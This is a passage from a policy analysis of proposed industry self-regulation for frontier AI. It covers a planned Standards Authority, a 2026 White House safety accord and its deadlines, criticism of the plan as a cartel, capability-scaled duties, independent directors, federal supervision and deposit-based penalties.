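Without the federal government, the plan lacks the two most important features of FINRA's design, a law requiring developers to join and a public agency to review the authority's actions. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. Unless the founders add some, it will resemble early Responsible Care more than FINRA, the regulator it is supposed to copy.

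### The White House accord

Five days after that report, President Trump signed a different agreement at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign it.

The accord of 29 September and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" are the same document, although the several names used in reports make it look like more than one agreement. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, used the second name for a four-point plan signed after the same meeting, and listed xAI where others listed its owner. The reports also quote the same clause, except that in Duball's version companies must ensure that models do not hack systems in "intended ways". The copy that Trump posted has "unintended", the only wording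 that makes sense, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The companies promised controls on what their models can do, internal staff with enough authority to monitor them, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Zuckerberg, who had opposed a regulator, signed it and described it as a start.

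The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed some on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Give a group of its own staff the job of watching over model safety, engage an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
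| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check its compliance |

The dates are an improvement because anyone can now see in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and a company could meet the hiring deadline by choosing a firm with little experience of AI. The order of events is also unhelpful, because companies must choose their auditors before the Standards Authority exists to certify any, and more than two years before California requires AI auditors to register.

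The board committee would judge whether the company had complied, and the company promises only to "aim" to hold the committee's first meeting by the end of January. A committee of independent directors is a better judge than the chief executive, but directors owe their duties to shareholders. They may reasonably object to a risk that could bankrupt the company and care less about one that falls on people outside it.

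In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation, welcomed the accord as a step towards a standard for self-regulation. He added that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the harm.

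The accord may be more enforceable than its signatories expect. Consumer protection law generally prohibits companies from misleading the public, so a company that advertises a safety promise and breaks it may face a lawsuit. California's attorney general has already accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell regulators. This is sensible advice for a client, but if every company follows it, their next promises will be vaguer.

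Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's vice chairs, leads the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal agency for such cases. He could use the accord as a list of claims to check. But Trump left the commission out when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

### Broad principles and detailed specifications

Several AI companies made another set of promises in Britain, the Dumfries House Principles, a few weeks before the first deadlines. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises conferences, drafted the principles, which followed a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland about two months earlier. LaCasse lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The ten principles call for a "human-centred approach" to AI. That phrase may help people from different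 countries start a conversation, but it is too vague for an inspector to determine when a company has breached it.

The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and the Linux Foundation hosts, will turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. The specifications will be open and modular. For example, a small firm that builds a medical app on another company's model could reuse the evidence about that model and pay only to have its own app assessed.

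Appia has no power to punish anyone, but its work would help any enforcer, because a fine is much easier to defend if the company knew beforehand exactly what the assessor would measure.

### The case for industry rules, and the cartel objection

An industry body can move faster than a legislature, replacing an outdated test within weeks, and it can match the salaries that draw experts into AI companies. Even some government specialists prefer to start with agreed practice. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute said it would contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort and was not seeking to impose requirements. It hopes the resulting practices will later inform formal standards.

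Speed and expertise do not make the rules fair, though. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere has its own reasons to resist, since its safety framework scored lowest among twelve companies. His question is still a good one, because three companies that decide which models count as frontier also decide which competitors need permission to launch.

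李 reported a different criticism from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding an organisation, which may not solve the problem. The Standards Authority's three founders, all already Forum members, could answer this by explaining what the Authority would do that the Forum cannot.

Compulsory tests would also add to the fixed costs that weigh on small firms. If testing each new model cost $500,000, the tests for one model would take 0.01 per cent of yearly sales at a company that sells $5 billion a year, and 10 per cent at one that sells $5 million. The smaller firm may release fewer models, or stop training its own and rent one from a company that helped write the rules.

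Under the plan, Meta and many open-source developers are reportedly not expected to face the first round of assessments, but their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. Those developers would then have to follow rules that others had written and tested to suit themselves.

The public has no reported role in the plan either, although 73 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. In the same poll, 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow development.

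### Duties scaled to capability

The usual response to concerns about fixed costs is to base each developer's duties on what its model can do. The developer of a modest model might only have to report serious incidents. If a model approached a dangerous ability, its developer could have it take a standard test, which the shared body would pay for. Only the most capable models would need a full audit.

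Choosing the threshold is hard. If the body fixes it at the level of today's best models, a small developer that is a year behind will cross it next year. If the threshold rises with the best models, as the Forum's definition of a frontier model does, the small developer stays exempt, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon also becomes exempt once newer models overtake it.

The threshold should therefore stay fixed for abilities that remain dangerous, while the body works to make the tests cheaper. By the time smaller firms reach the threshold, the first companies will have paid to develop the tests, and running them again should cost much less. For abilities that become less dangerous as defences improve, such as exploiting old software flaws, the body could raise the threshold on a published date.

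### Directors who do not work for the companies

A majority of independent directors would help, provided that the companies do not choose them. A separate panel with no one from the industry, rather than the board, should hear the evidence and decide individual cases. If OpenAI appears to have broken a rule, Google's representative on the board has a commercial interest in a heavy penalty but also an interest in a lenient precedent, in case Google is accused later.

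University researchers are natural candidates for both the board and the panel, but they can contribute little if they have to prepare in their spare time, so the body should pay them for this work. It should also get a written promise from every member that researchers' access to models will not depend on how they vote. A scientific academy could appoint the researchers, which would be better than letting companies pick academics they already fund.

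Small developers should elect their own directors, as small brokers do at FINRA. People who represent the public need other support, such as a technical adviser who works only for them. Otherwise they may have to choose between trusting the companies' experts and opposing everything.

### Government supervision

A public agency could approve the body's rules after open consultation, hear appeals, and take over if the body failed to act. Federal supervision would also answer part of the legal objection, because courts have been wary of letting private bodies, even established ones, hold unchecked power over an industry. In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker until the government had reviewed the decision.

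Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) went further in its August blueprint, arguing that every covered developer's published safety framework should have to meet minimum federal standards. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed independent verification, compulsory incident reporting and a "power to stop" among ten gaps in the country's protection.

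Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three bills before the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act has the strictest release rules, since developers would need approval before launching an advanced model. Such a regulator could use a shared body's tests but make the final decision itself, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission works alongside INPO.

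Supervision is less useful if companies can influence the supervisor. Trump has called warnings about AI's risks "hoaxes", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. A competitor would have reason to worry if the White House could quietly decide whose model to delay, although the donation does not prove that anyone bought influence. An agency that must publish its reasons and defend them in court would be harder to influence but slower.

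### Penalties that companies could accept now

Companies do not need to wait for Congress to give a shared body power to enforce its rules. Each member could deposit money that an independent panel may take if the member breaks a rule. If 25 per cent of breaches were detected, a $50 million deposit would create an expected penalty of $12.5 million, which would deter any breach worth less than that. This could make a company report incidents on time and give auditors the files they ask for, but it would not stop the company from rushing out its most important model of the year. Catching half of all breaches would double the expected penalty, as would doubling the deposit.

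The deposit would have to be smaller for smaller developers, and the panel would have to show any accused member the evidence and let it reply. Fair procedure also has legal value. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their telephone lines to a Texas broker without telling him why. The exchange may have had a good reason, but because it never gave the broker a hearing, it could not use its role as a regulator as a defense against antitrust law.
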